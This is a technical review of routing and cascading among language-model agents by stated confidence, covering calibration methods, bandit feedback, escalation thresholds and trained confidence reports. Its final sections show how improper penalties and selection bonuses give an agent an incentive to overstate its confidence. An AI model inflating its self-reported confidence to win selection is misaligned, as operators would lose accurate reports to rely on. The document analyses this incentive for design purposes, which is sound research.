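The bands and the shrinkage also contributed little. Armstrong tested six changes of task, and after five of them ECE was about the same with one band per agent as with three. Three bands were clearly better only on a second set of programming problems with stricter tests. Removing the shrinkage changed ECE by less than 0.1 points in four cases and improved it by about a point in the other two. One likely reason is that models rarely report low confidence. When nearly all an agent's scores fall in the top band, the factor for that band is almost the same as the agent's overall factor.

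### How much of the gain is track record

Armstrong also tested selection among 18 models, starting with no history. On BigCodeBench, the models' average confidence correlated at −0.69 with their success rates, so weaker models tended to be more confident. Raw pairwise resolution was 42%, and MARGIN raised it to 63%. The orchestrator chose a right answer on 27.9% of tasks, up from 13.9%.

Many of the raw decisions were ties, which were broken using a fixed order of models. The next table shows the results with ties broken at random instead.

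| Tasks | Ties with raw scores | Ties with MARGIN | Right answer chosen, raw | Right answer chosen, MARGIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 62.2% | 16.1% | 86.2% | 95.0% |
| MBPP (basic Python problems) | 59.9% | 3.2% | 81.6% | 92.2% |
| BigCodeBench | 78.5% | 1.2% | 15.1% | 27.9% |

The gains hardly depend on how the orchestrator breaks ties, but they may owe little to the agents' judgement of particular answers. Within a band, and leaving shrinkage aside, the corrected score is

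corrected score = recent accuracy × (stated confidence / usual stated confidence)

If an agent always reports the same confidence, its corrected score equals its recent accuracy, whatever confidence it reports. If two agents both report between 0.85 and 0.95 and average 0.90, the one with 60% accuracy gets corrected scores from 0.57 to 0.63, and the one with 70% accuracy gets scores from 0.66 to 0.74. The orchestrator always chooses the second agent, as it would if it ignored confidence and compared only recent accuracy.

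Always choosing the better of two agents could also give a pairwise resolution of 63%, without using confidence. Using one band instead of three had only a small effect, which is consistent with this, because a single factor mostly removes an agent's offset.

The October version does not compare MARGIN with the best single model, but the May version, which used 19 models on BigCodeBench, does. Always using the best model gave 32.4% on BigCodeBench, while MARGIN with verbalized confidence gave 27.5%. On two other programming sets, MARGIN was ahead of the best model by less than one point. MARGIN did better when the confidence score was based on agreement across repeated answers, reaching 35.0% on BigCodeBench, but this requires running every model several times.

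These results suggest that most of the improvement with verbalized confidence comes from learning which models are good. This is still useful, because an orchestrator may not know at the start which model is best. A more direct test would have the orchestrator choose by recent accuracy alone, then measure how much stated confidence adds on the same answers.

### When only the chosen agent gets feedback

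In the tests so far, MARGIN received the outcome for every agent on every task. In ordinary use, the orchestrator often receives only the outcome for the answer it used. To test this case, Armstrong gave MARGIN full feedback before the change of task, and afterwards only the outcome for the agent with the highest corrected score. After the move from HumanEval to BigCodeBench, ECE was 0.465, compared with 0.130 under full feedback. After the move from MBPP, it was 0.418, compared with 0.119. In mathematics and general knowledge, ECE rose by about 0.06.

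The unchosen agents kept corrections that suited the easier tasks. The other learning methods had the same problem, and their ECE after the move from HumanEval works out to between 0.55 and 0.64, based on the published differences. These figures cover every agent's answers, including those the orchestrator didn't use, so they don't show how much worse the orchestrator's choices became.

An orchestrator that gets feedback only on the agents it chooses will lower a score that is too high when the agent fails, but it may never correct a score that is too low, because it may not choose that agent again and so gets no new evidence. Suppose agent A is right 70% of the time and agent B 80%, but by chance B gets only five of its first ten tasks right. An orchestrator that compares success rates will keep choosing A, whose record stays near 70%, and may never give B enough tasks to show that it is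 better.

To find out, it sometimes has to choose an agent that looks worse. This is called exploration, and problems of this kind are called bandits, after slot machines that reveal a payout only when someone plays them. In a contextual bandit, the orchestrator also sees information about the request before choosing. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) lists three common strategies:

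- Epsilon-greedy selection sends a small share of requests to agents at random.
- Upper-confidence selection adds a bonus for uncertainty to each agent's estimated success.
- Thompson sampling draws a plausible success rate for each agent, given the evidence so far, and chooses the agent with the highest draw.

A simple upper-confidence score is

score = observed success rate + β / √n

where n is the number of outcomes for that agent and β sets how much the orchestrator explores. With β = 1, an agent with 70% success over 400 tasks scores 0.75, and one with 50% over ten tasks scores 0.82. The orchestrator tries the second agent again, and the bonus shrinks as evidence accumulates.

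Exploration means giving some users a worse answer. If an orchestrator sends 5% of requests to an agent whose success rate is 20 percentage points lower, the overall success rate falls by one percentage point. A system like 3S can avoid part of this loss if somebody checks the unused previews.

In *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*, Wei, Pal and colleagues (2026) show how valuable such checks can be. They simulated 60,000 requests to six language models and limited how many the router could send for checking. The table shows regret, the total quality lost compared with choosing the best model for each request.

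| Requests checked | Regret when all six models are checked | Regret when only the chosen model is checked |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 673 | 3,583 |
| 5,000 | 214 | 2,296 |
| 20,000 | 74 | 1,568 |

Checking all six models on 1,000 requests (6,000 judgements) led to less than half the regret of 20,000 judgements on chosen models alone. When the router could learn only about chosen models, making 5,000 checks on the most informative past requests reduced regret from 3,021 to 2,296. The router used the text of the requests, not the models' confidence, so the experiment measures the value of feedback but doesn't test self-reports.

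### Confidence as one input among several

The IBM researchers behind the early orchestrators saw bandits as a way to learn what each agent's confidence means. Sreedharan and colleagues suggested bandits in a footnote as a more sophisticated alternative to a normaliser. Upadhyay and colleagues had already built a bandit for Customer Assistant, a system with nine agents for subjects such as payroll, travel and health benefits.

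The method encodes the words of the request, each agent's confidence and each agent's guess at the user's intent as one list of 721 numbers. It estimates an agent's chance of success as a weighted sum of these numbers, with separate weights for each agent, and chooses an agent by Thompson sampling. After each choice, it updates the chosen agent's weights.

Since x includes every agent's confidence, one agent's score can change the estimate for another. This could solve the earlier example of agents A and B, in which A was right 90% of the time when B reported 0.7 and 30% when B reported 0.5. A weighted sum can capture this exactly:

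A's chance of success = 3 × B's confidence − 1.2

The orchestrator would then choose the better agent each time. But with nine agents, this would mean learning 721 weights per agent, or 6,489 in total, whereas MARGIN keeps six running averages per agent.

Upadhyay and colleagues also limited how many agents the orchestrator could run for each request. In simulations with 28,412 requests, running only two agents and using their confidence and intent worked better than choosing from the request alone. When the agents' outputs changed over time, the orchestrator had to run about three to do better. The requests came from the agents' own training examples, so the researchers lowered the confidences and added noise to reduce bias. The result supports using the agents' outputs, but it doesn't show how much the learned weights improved on raw scores, because the researchers didn't compare the bandit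 with choosing the agent with the highest confidence.

### New agents and late or missing outcomes

A newly added agent has no record, so MARGIN initially accepts its stated confidence without correction while discounting that of established agents. Suppose the best established agent has a corrected score of 0.60, and a newcomer states 0.95 but is right only 40% of the time. If its successes arrive at that average rate, the newcomer's corrected score takes about 23 tasks to fall below 0.60, and a router that picks the highest score keeps choosing it until then. A capable newcomer that states 0.55 may never get a task because its score starts below 0.60.

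In the May version, Armstrong tried starting new models with the average correction for the existing pool. When seven models joined four established ones, their ECE with full feedback was 0.077 after 50 outcomes. Without the starting correction, their ECE took more than 200 outcomes to fall below 0.10. Starting from the average works best when the new model resembles the others. The three models that Suvarna and colleagues tested on terminal tasks overestimated their success by 13 to 38 points, so an average correction would have been far off for some of them.

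Another option is to test agents before they join. *OrcaRouter* (2026) describes a router that starts with results from tests that every model answers, then learns from the models it chooses during use. Its operators can add, remove or update models between periods of use. The router in *ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) instead sends a new model a short run of requests before letting it compete normally. In a test with three existing models, integrating a fourth took about 142 requests.

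ParetoBandit also revisits neglected models by increasing their uncertainty bonus as time passes. It reduces the weight of outcomes as they age, to about 37% of the original after 333 requests. This lets the router detect that a model has improved, but only if it tries that model again.

Using outcomes that arrive late requires keeping records. Taberner-Miller stores a summary of each request so that feedback arriving hours later can still update the right estimates, and the router doesn't count a model as neglected while that model's results are pending. MARGIN similarly keeps a record of each pending score. Neither measure removes the delay. If outcomes arrive 50 tasks late, the orchestrator will handle at least 50 tasks after a sudden change before its corrections begin to respond.

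Missing outcomes are harder to handle because they are rarely missing at random. IBM deployed Customer Assistant to more than 100,000 users, who could give each response a thumbs up or down. Suppose users rate 5% of one agent's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. If the agent is right 80% of the time, only half its ratings will be positive. A second agent that is right 70% of the time will appear better if its users rate right and wrong answers equally often.

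An orchestrator could predict some of the missing outcomes. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (2026) proposes using earlier data or evaluations across models to estimate how unchosen models would have done. These estimates can carry over old mistakes if the models or tasks have since changed. Experts can provide more reliable evidence by checking a random sample of each agent's answers, whether or not users rated them. Customer Assistant already lets experts label responses, so it could collect such a sample.

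## Passing work to a stronger agent when confidence is low

Unlike highest-score selection, a cascade does not need confidence scores to be comparable across agents, because the orchestrator compares only the first agent's score with a threshold. The cascade's performance depends on the threshold and on how well the stronger agent handles the requests it receives.

### Where to put the threshold

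Let p be the first agent's chance of being right on a request, and q the stronger agent's. Let k be the accuracy that the extra cost of escalating is worth. If a call to the stronger agent costs one cent, and turning a wrong answer into a right one is worth 20 cents, then k is 1/20, or 5 percentage points. The orchestrator should keep the first answer when

p ≥ q − k

The first agent's own cost doesn't appear in the rule, because the orchestrator has already paid it.

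If the stronger agent is right 92% of the time and k is 5 points, the threshold is 0.87. If the first agent overstates its chances by 15 points, an answer it reports at 0.87 passes with only a 72% chance of being right. Escalating that answer would have raised expected accuracy by 20 points, well above k. None of this agent's answers should pass, because even one reported at 1.00 has only an 85% chance of being right. If the agent overstated by 10 points instead, raising the threshold to 0.97 would solve the problem.

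Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration*, derive this rule and prove a limit on the harm from poor calibration. If q is the same at every confidence level, the average loss can't exceed the average gap between the stated and true chances of being right. The loss is often smaller than that gap, because a calibration error matters only if it moves a score across the threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0.87 and an agent reports 0.99 for answers that have a 90% chance of being right, there is no loss because both values are above the threshold.

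In *Conformal Cascade* (2026), the operator sets an error budget instead of a confidence threshold. For each request, the method builds a set of answers meant to include the right one, and it accepts the first agent's answer only if the set contains only one. The error guarantee in methods like this usually holds on average across all requests, so if the first agent keeps half of them, a 5% budget could still leave 10% of the kept answers wrong.

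### When the stronger agent struggles too

The 92% in the example is the stronger agent's average accuracy over all requests, but a cascade escalates the harder ones. The rule should use the stronger agent's accuracy on requests where the first agent reports a given confidence. If the stronger agent is right on only 80% of requests near the threshold, the threshold should be about 0.75. A threshold of 0.87 would then lead to many escalations where the gain in accuracy doesn't justify the cost.

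Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, states the condition for the best threshold s as

stronger agent's accuracy at s − first agent's accuracy at s = λ × cost of the stronger agent

where λ is the accuracy that the operator wants for each unit of money. The operator can estimate both accuracies by running the two agents on a sample of requests with known answers.

A single threshold works well if the gain from escalating shrinks as confidence rises. Bouchard checked this for one pair of models on each of five benchmarks, and it held over 90% to 100% of the confidence range, depending on the benchmark. In mathematics and programming, the gain disappeared or turned negative near the top of the range, so escalating the first agent's most confident answers could make them worse.

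Escalation can also bring little gain on the hardest requests. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* points out that both agents tend to be right on easy questions and wrong on very hard ones, so escalation helps mainly on questions of intermediate difficulty. If the first agent has a 20% chance of being right and the stronger one 22%, the 2-point gain doesn't justify an escalation cost equivalent to 5 percentage points of accuracy. A cascade with a single confidence threshold escalates the request anyway.

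Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, measured how much this matters on three kinds of multiple-choice task. They paired small models (1 to 1.7 billion parameters) with larger ones (3 to 4 billion) from the same three families. They measured confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the model's top two options. The last column compares escalating the least confident half of the requests with escalating a random half.

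| Task | Larger model's accuracy | Both models wrong | AUROC for finding mistakes that the larger model corrects | Gain over random escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 63–74% | 21–28% | 0.612 | 1.4 to 4.7 points |
| Topic classification | 83–86% | 11–12% | 0.705 | 2.5 to 5.6 points |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 24–29% | 64–67% | 0.510 | −1.0 to 1.1 points |

On the reasoning questions, the larger models usually failed too, and low confidence didn't identify the mistakes that were worth escalating. Selecting requests by confidence gave 20% to 25% accuracy, while perfect selection of the same number would have given 33% to 36%. Even in the most confident fifth of their answers, the small models were wrong 63% to 86% of the time. Commercial cascades generally use much more capable models, so the exact figures may not apply to them.

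### The Khan Academy study

Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, tested cascades of commercial models at Khan Academy, an education organisation. In some of Khan Academy's high-school maths tests, students solve a problem and then explain their reasoning to a chatbot. A second model reads the conversation and decides whether the student has met a criterion, such as understanding a particular concept. Burleigh used 2,100 of these decisions, from 1,200 conversations about four problems. Three experts judged each case, and their majority view counted as correct.

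Each small model gave its decision and a short reason, then the probability from 0 to 100 that the decision was correct. The large model from the same company also scored every case, so Burleigh could calculate the results for any threshold. He measured agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Plain accuracy would be misleading because a program that always answered "not met" would be right 75% of the time.

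For each pair, Burleigh chose the cheapest threshold that kept kappa within 0.02 of the large model's. If none did, he chose the one with the highest kappa.

| | Claude Haiku 4.5, then Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 nano, then GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, then Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model's AUROC | 0.857 | 0.757 | 0.678 |
| Distinct confidence values | 13 | 36 | 3 |
| Threshold | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
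| Decisions escalated | 7% | 47% | 13% |
| Kappa: small, large | 0.783, 0.819 | 0.677, 0.770 | 0.740, 0.810 |
| Kappa: cascade | 0.802 | 0.763 | 0.783 |
| Cost per 1,000 decisions: small, large | $1.64, $9.49 | $0.30, $6.88 | $0.39, $5.59 |
| Saving over the large model | 76% | 49% | 81% |
| Kappa on escalated cases: small, large | 0.211, 0.471 | 0.502, 0.669 | 0.250, 0.513 |

The Gemini cascade could not get within 0.02 of its large model. Flash-Lite reported only three confidence values, nearly always close to 1, so a threshold could split its decisions in very few places. At 0.99, the highest threshold Burleigh tried, the cascade escalated 13% of decisions and could not identify the mistakes among the rest. A system called COREA addresses this kind of weakness by training the small model's confidence.

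Burleigh concludes that the quality of the confidence signal is the bottleneck. This is probably right for Flash-Lite, but the size of the gap between the small and large models also matters. Flash-Lite started 0.070 below its large model, while Haiku started only 0.036 below. The Gemini cascade closed about three fifths of its gap and the Claude cascade about half. The Gemini cascade still scored 0.026 below its large model, a statistically clear shortfall (95% interval 0.010 to 0.042). The Claude cascade scored 0.017 below its large model, but the interval ran from 0.039 below to 0.005 above, so its shortfall may be as large as the Gemini cascade's.

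The GPT cascade escalated nearly half the decisions to come close to its large model's performance. Weaker discrimination and the large gap between the two GPT models are more likely explanations than underconfidence, which Burleigh proposes because GPT-5.4 nano's average confidence was 82% and its accuracy 88%. He chose the threshold from outcomes, so adding six points to every score would have raised the best threshold by six points, and the cascade would have escalated the same decisions.

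Comparing the columns suggests that replacing a weak first agent can be a better use of money than escalating its answers. Haiku alone reached a kappa of 0.783 for $1.64 per 1,000 decisions, while the GPT cascade reached 0.763 for about $3.50. The two results are too close to say which agrees better with the experts, but Haiku costs less than half as much.

All three large models agreed with the experts much less on the escalated cases than overall. The small models were less confident where the experts disagreed, so part of this drop may come from cases where the right answer was unclear. Haiku's AUROC was 0.620 on the 10% of decisions where the experts disagreed, compared with 0.876 where they were unanimous.

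The cascades also cut response times, which matters when a student is waiting for the chatbot's next question. The median response time fell from 5.3 to 2.1 seconds for the Claude pair, though for an escalated decision both models have to run in turn.

### Replacing the first agent or sharing a threshold

Burleigh's method works on any confidence scale, but each threshold it produces suits only the first agent it was set for. Judging by the published averages and variances, applying GPT-5.4 nano's threshold of 0.80 to Flash-Lite would have escalated fewer than 2% of Flash-Lite's decisions, while applying Flash-Lite's threshold of 0.99 to GPT-5.4 nano would have escalated more than 80% of GPT-5.4 nano's decisions.

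Similar shifts occur when a model decides for itself whether to escalate. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) inferred the confidence thresholds that models seem to apply. The thresholds differed by 25 percentage points between Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-397B, and by 38 points between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini. Upgrading an agent within the same model family can therefore change how much work it passes on.

Calibrating each first agent separately can make a threshold reusable. In the cascade rule, the threshold depends on the stronger agent and its cost, so it can stay the same when a new first agent arrives, provided the new agent's scores are calibrated and the stronger agent does equally well on the requests passed to it. Zhang and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each model and used one threshold, the final model's accuracy, for the whole chain. With four image classifiers, this cut computation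 by 63% compared with always using the strongest, while accuracy fell from 86.74% to 86.05%. Adding a fifth, sixth and seventh model pushed computation back up.

#### Different kinds of answer

Even a single agent can use several scales. *Improving Cascade Routing for Structured Attribute Generation with Heterogeneous Confidence* (Mansoori, Scarinci and colleagues, 2026) studies a system at Amazon that fills in product details from catalogue text. A fine-tuned four-billion-parameter model returns either a value or an abstention, meaning the text supports no valid value. If the average log-probability of the model's output tokens is too low, the request goes to a 235-billion-parameter model.

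The same score means different things for values and abstentions. Wrong values often had low scores, so a threshold could catch many of them. Right and wrong abstentions were harder to separate, because 75% of the right ones and 47% of the wrong ones fell in the same top band of scores. There was also less to gain from escalating abstentions, because 88% of them were right.

The confidence scale also varied by type of value. A threshold equivalent to a token score of about 0.95 would have escalated 14% of yes-or-no values and 48% of free-text values, although their error rates were similar (19% and 22%). The researchers therefore set a separate threshold for each type and kept all the abstentions. In the next table, precision is the share of returned values that were right, and recall is the share of true values that the system found.

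| Policy | Escalated | Precision for values | Recall for values | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 0% | 79.1% | 90.2% | 1.0 |
| One threshold for everything | 28.4% | 81.2% | 84.8% | 6.3 |
| Thresholds by type, abstentions kept | 19.3% | 81.5% | 86.2% | 4.6 |
| Large model alone | 100% | 75.5% | 67.7% | 19.8 |

Separate thresholds gave slightly better results than one shared threshold and cost about a quarter less. Compared with the small model alone, the best cascade gained 2.4 points of precision but lost 4 points of recall and cost 4.6 times as much. The larger model was worse at values on its own, so it wasn't the stronger agent that the cascade rule assumes. It abstained in more of the cases where it should have, but only 39% of its abstentions were right.

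#### Different languages

Hossen and colleagues found a similar problem with languages. They ranked requests in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu together by confidence and escalated the lowest half. On average, they escalated 44% of English requests and 53% of Bangla ones. In one of the nine combinations of task and model family, the gap between the highest and lowest escalation rates for a language was 30 percentage points.

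Most of the unevenness in escalation rates seems to have brought little benefit, though unequal rates would be reasonable if some languages benefited more from escalation. When the researchers escalated the same share of each language, overall accuracy did not detectably change in seven of the nine combinations. Accuracy rose by 1.35 points on average in English and fell by about 0.3 to 0.6 points in the other three languages. Large differences in accuracy between languages remained, because the models were better at some than at others.

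### What calibration adds to a tuned threshold

Kotte (2026), in *UCCI*, built a cascade that calibrates its uncertainty score before setting a threshold. It extracts details such as the camera and lens from searches of a photo collection, using a small model with 4 billion parameters and a large one with 12 billion. The score is based on the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens at each step. Isotonic regression turns this score into a probability of error, which reduced ECE from 0.12 to 0.03. The system then picks the threshold that sends the fewest searches to the large model while meeting an accuracy target on separate data.

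Kotte proves that no other rule based on this score can do better under three assumptions:

- The large model costs more than the small one.
- The large model is equally accurate whichever requests it receives.
- The estimated error probabilities are correct.

The second assumption is the least likely to hold in general, but it nearly held here. The large model had an F1 of 0.928 on escalated requests and 0.932 on all requests. The assumption failed in the Khan Academy study, where Opus's kappa fell from 0.819 overall to 0.471 on escalated cases. One reason for the difference may be that UCCI escalated about half its requests, so the escalated group was more like the full set.

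At an F1 of 0.91, UCCI had an average cost of 2.08, where the small model costs 1 and the large one 3.02. A method that used a threshold on the same uncertainty score without calibrating it cost 2.18. UCCI calibrates with isotonic regression, which keeps the scores in order apart from ties, so any threshold on the calibrated scores escalates the same requests as some threshold on the raw ones. The difference between the two methods must therefore come from where each put its threshold, although Kotte credits calibration more than threshold tuning for UCCI's results.

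With one first agent and enough past outcomes, calibration doesn't improve the best available trade-off between cost and accuracy, but it lets an operator calculate a new threshold from the cascade rule when prices change, without retesting every possible value.

### Paying for the first answer

Since the first agent runs on every request, the saving compared with always using the stronger agent is

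saving = share of requests kept − (first agent's cost / stronger agent's cost)

In the Khan Academy study, Haiku handled 93% of decisions without escalating them and cost 17% as much as Opus, which gives the 76% saving. Zhang and colleagues' two-model cascade avoided 47% of calls to the larger language model, but the smaller one cost 31% as much, so the saving was only 16%. The cascade was also 1.3 points more accurate than the larger model alone, partly because it combined the two models' outputs on some escalated questions.

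Kotte reports a 31% saving for UCCI, but the calculation omits the cost of running the small model on escalated requests. The small model has to run on every request to produce its uncertainty score, and the published costs imply that the system escalated about 53% of requests. Including the omitted cost should raise the average cost from 2.08 to about 2.6 and reduce the saving to about 13%.

Estimating confidence from repeated answers makes the first step even more expensive. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* found that agreement across a small model's answers identified its mistakes on school mathematics well, with an AUROC of 0.871. But if the small model answers each request ten times and the cascade escalates 30% of requests, the cascade saves money only if an answer from the large model costs more than 14.3 times as much as one from the small model.

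Counting requests can also overstate the saving if the escalated ones take longer to process. In the tests by Hossen and colleagues, escalating half the requests cut total running time by 0.9% to 32.3%, depending on the model family. They suggest that the saving can nearly disappear when the requests escalated for low confidence are unusually long.

Bouchard used a pool of eight models to compare cascades with a simple router, which reads the request and picks a model before any of them answers. The table shows how much less each method cost than always using the most accurate model, while reaching 90% of that model's accuracy.

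| Benchmark | Best two-model cascade | Longer fixed chain | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (many subjects) | 73.7% | 59.3% | 73.7% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 74.5% | 67.2% | 59.9% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 79.5% | 66.7% | 81.2% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 15.1% | 1.3% | 26.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 56.1% | 41.4% | 64.9% |

The longer chains saved less on every benchmark because hard requests incurred the cost of several cheaper answers before reaching a stronger model. Letting the system skip models in the chain brought the savings back to about the level of the best pair, but not meaningfully above it.

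Over the full range of budgets, the router beat the best cascade on every benchmark except TriviaQA, though only barely on MATH. On three of the four benchmarks where it won, its signal was weaker than the first model's confidence. It won mainly by sending hard requests straight to a larger model without first getting an answer from a smaller one. On TriviaQA, the question text was almost useless for predicting which model would be needed (AUROC of about 0.49), so it was worth getting a first answer to measure the model's confidence.

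## Training agents to report confidence, and their incentive to overstate it

Training can remove an agent's offset and make its scores separate right answers from wrong ones, whereas a fitted map can only do the first. Training rewards the agent for reports that match its results, so it works best when the agent gains nothing else from the report. If the router chooses the agent with the highest score, and being chosen benefits the agent or its developer, there is also an incentive to overstate confidence.

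### Which penalties reward an honest report

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule. If an answer has a chance q of being right and the agent reports c, the expected penalty is q(1 − q) + (c − q)², which is lowest when c equals q.

Some penalties that look just as reasonable reward exaggeration. If the penalty is the plain distance between the report and the outcome, its expected value is

q(1 − c) + (1 − q)c = q + (1 − 2q)c

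When q is 0.6, an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.48, while a report of 1 has an expected penalty of 0.40. Under this rule, an agent minimizes its expected penalty by reporting 1 whenever q is above 0.5 and 0 whenever q is below 0.5.

### Self-REF's confidence tokens

Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, presented Self-REF, which adds two tokens to a model's vocabulary, one for "confident" and one for "unconfident". The paper appeared at the ICML conference in 2025. The model first answers a set of training questions, and a program attaches the confident token to each right answer and the unconfident token to each wrong one. The researchers then fine-tune the model on these examples, so that it learns to add the fitting token to its own answers. They exclude the text of the wrong answers from the learning signal, so the model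 learns to doubt them without learning to repeat them. For a new answer,

confidence = P(confident) / [P(confident) + P(unconfident)]

The usual fine-tuning loss is also a proper scoring rule, so in principle this score should approach the true chance of being right. But the method allows some wrong answers to be dropped from the training data. Keeping only half of them would raise the ideal score for an answer with a 0.6 chance of being right to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. This raises the scores without changing their order, so it matters little in a cascade with a tuned threshold.

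The test used such a cascade, in which a small model answered first and passed its least confident questions to Llama 3 70B. The table shows the share of questions Llama 3 8B had to pass on for the cascade to match the large model's accuracy.

| Confidence score | MMLU | OpenbookQA (science) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MedQA (medicine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 100% | 75% | 92% | 100% |
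| Token probability | 100% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Token probability after fine-tuning | 90% | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Self-REF | 39% | 49% | 65% | 40% |

The third row is the fairest comparison. Fine-tuning can make the small model better at the task as well as at judging itself, and the large model had no such training.

The fine-tuned token probabilities had a better Brier score than Self-REF on MMLU (0.206 against 0.320), yet needed far more escalation. The escalation rates are safer evidence than the calibration figures, some of which are hard to reconcile. On GSM8K, Self-REF has an ECE of 0.019 and a Brier score of 0.400, but under the usual definitions an ECE that low should keep the Brier score to about 0.27 or less.

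Self-REF transferred unevenly to new questions. Training on OpenbookQA instead of MMLU raised the share of MMLU questions that Mistral 7B had to pass to another model from 70% to 75%. For Llama 3 8B, the share rose from 39% to 70%, more than the "slight degradation" that Chuang and colleagues describe. The Mistral cascade combined models from two developers but used only Mistral's confidence score, so the test doesn't show whether agents from two developers would score themselves on the same scale after this training.

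### DiSRouter's choice to answer or pass

*DiSRouter* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, October 2025) arranges five Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in a chain. Each model either answers a question or passes it to the next by writing "I don't know", so no model reports a numerical confidence. A model refuses before attempting an answer, and refusing takes less than 5% of the time an answer would, so the chain saves most of the time that an ordinary cascade spends on its first answer.

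Training has two stages. In the first, each model tries every training question several times. If its success rate falls below a threshold, the researchers replace its response with the refusal, and they fine-tune the model on the result. The second stage is reinforcement learning with these rewards:

right answer: 1

wrong answer: 0

refusal: √(1 − α)

The prompt describes in words the weight α that the user puts on cost. A model with a chance p of being right earns an average reward of p by answering, so it does best to answer when p exceeds the reward for refusing. This threshold is 0.89 when accuracy matters most (α = 0.2), 0.71 in the balanced setting (α = 0.5) and 0.45 when cost matters most (α = 0.8). The threshold doesn't depend on the next model's ability, so each model can train alone. When Zheng and colleagues removed two of the five models without retraining the rest, the balanced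 score fell only from 0.61 to 0.60.

That score, called utility, is accuracy minus α times cost. The best outside router, GraphRouter, reached 0.53 in the balanced setting. DiSRouter and GraphRouter were both right 77% of the time, but DiSRouter's average cost was 0.32, compared with 0.46 for GraphRouter. On three sets of questions outside the training data, DiSRouter scored 0.48, compared with 0.42 for the best outside router.

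Zheng and colleagues conclude that a model's own assessment is more effective than an outside one. Their baselines make this hard to judge. One router used RoBERTa, a small text classifier, and two others used a model with half a billion parameters, while the agents assessing themselves had up to 14 billion. In a more direct test, they compared predictions of whether the 7-billion-parameter agent would answer a question correctly. The agent was right 80% of the time when it decided whether to answer or refuse, compared with 71% for a trained Llama 3 8B and 56% for a small classifier. Size explains little of the gap between the agent and Llama, but Llama also comes from a different model family, which may have been weaker at these subjects.

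Other work suggests that a judge's strength matters more than whether it is judging its own answers. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained two large models to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU, with the answers in view. Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama 3 70B's success better than Llama did. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) trained simple predictors of correctness on models' internal states and found that, on full test sets, a model's own states gave little or no advantage over another model's. Full test sets may hide some of that advantage, because models often succeed and fail on the same questions, and routing depends on the questions where they differ. DiSRouter's results therefore support trained self-assessment over small outside routers. A strong outside judge might do as well, but running a 72-billion-parameter model to route questions among much smaller ones would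 use up the compute that routing is meant to save.

All five agents came from one developer and had the same training and rewards. If each agent came from a different developer that chose its own reward for refusing, every agent would have a different threshold.

### COREA's reward for calibration

COREA trains a small model to write a better number. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning*, presented it at the EACL conference. The model reasons, answers and states a confidence from 0 to 1. During reinforcement learning it tries each question eight times, and each attempt earns

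reward = correct + format − |p̂ − c|

where "correct" is 1 or 0, "format" rewards a readable reply, and p̂ is the share of the eight attempts that were right. The last term resembles the plain distance that rewards exaggeration, but it measures the distance to a success rate and not to a single outcome. If six attempts in eight succeed, the best report is 0.75.

All eight attempts share that target, so the model learns from the reward how hard a question is for it, not which attempts succeeded. Its confidence scores are therefore better suited to a cascade than to choosing between rival answers to the same question.

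The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 16,000 mathematics problems. The table averages results over similar problems and five new datasets, two of them outside mathematics.

| Source of the confidence score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated, before training | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Stated, after training for correct answers only | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Router that reads only the question | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Predictor trained on the small model's internal states | 0.17 | 0.72 |
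| Stated, after training with a Brier reward | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Stated, after training with COREA's reward | 0.12 | 0.72 |

Training made the model's self-reported confidence, previously uninformative, useful without lowering accuracy. The predictor reached the same AUROC, but it needs access to the model's internals, which an orchestrator rarely has.

The team also tried penalizing the absolute difference between reported confidence and each single outcome. In theory this should have driven every report to 0 or 1, but the ECE was 0.16, about the same as with the Brier reward. Eighty training steps may have been too few for the model to learn the exaggeration that this rule rewards.

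In the cascade, the small model passed a question to Qwen2.5-32B whenever its confidence fell below the large model's average accuracy. Compared with using the large model alone, this saved 21.5% of the cost on new mathematics problems and 16.8% on the other new questions, and lost 1.7 percentage points of accuracy in each case. It saved only 6.7% on problems similar to the training ones. Some other methods saved more but lost more accuracy, and COREA had the best trade-off only near the top of the accuracy range. The reward also cut ECE from 0.47 to 0.02 on Llama 3.1 8B, but both models in the main cascade came from the Qwen family. The trained scores still clustered on a few values, so ties would remain a problem when selecting the highest score.

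### How a bonus for selection changes the best report

Now suppose that the agent pays the Brier penalty but also receives a bonus b whenever the orchestrator selects it. Let S(c) be its chance of selection if it reports c. Its expected payoff is

b × S(c) − q(1 − q) − (c − q)²

At the best report, a slightly higher c gains as much from selection as it loses through the penalty:

b × S′(c) = 2(c − q)

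c = q + b × S′(c) / 2

With a bonus of 0.4 and a slope S′ of 0.5, the agent does best by overstating its confidence by 0.1. If its true chance is 0.6, it reports 0.7. This adds 0.01 to its penalty but raises its chance of selection by 5 percentage points, which is worth 0.02.

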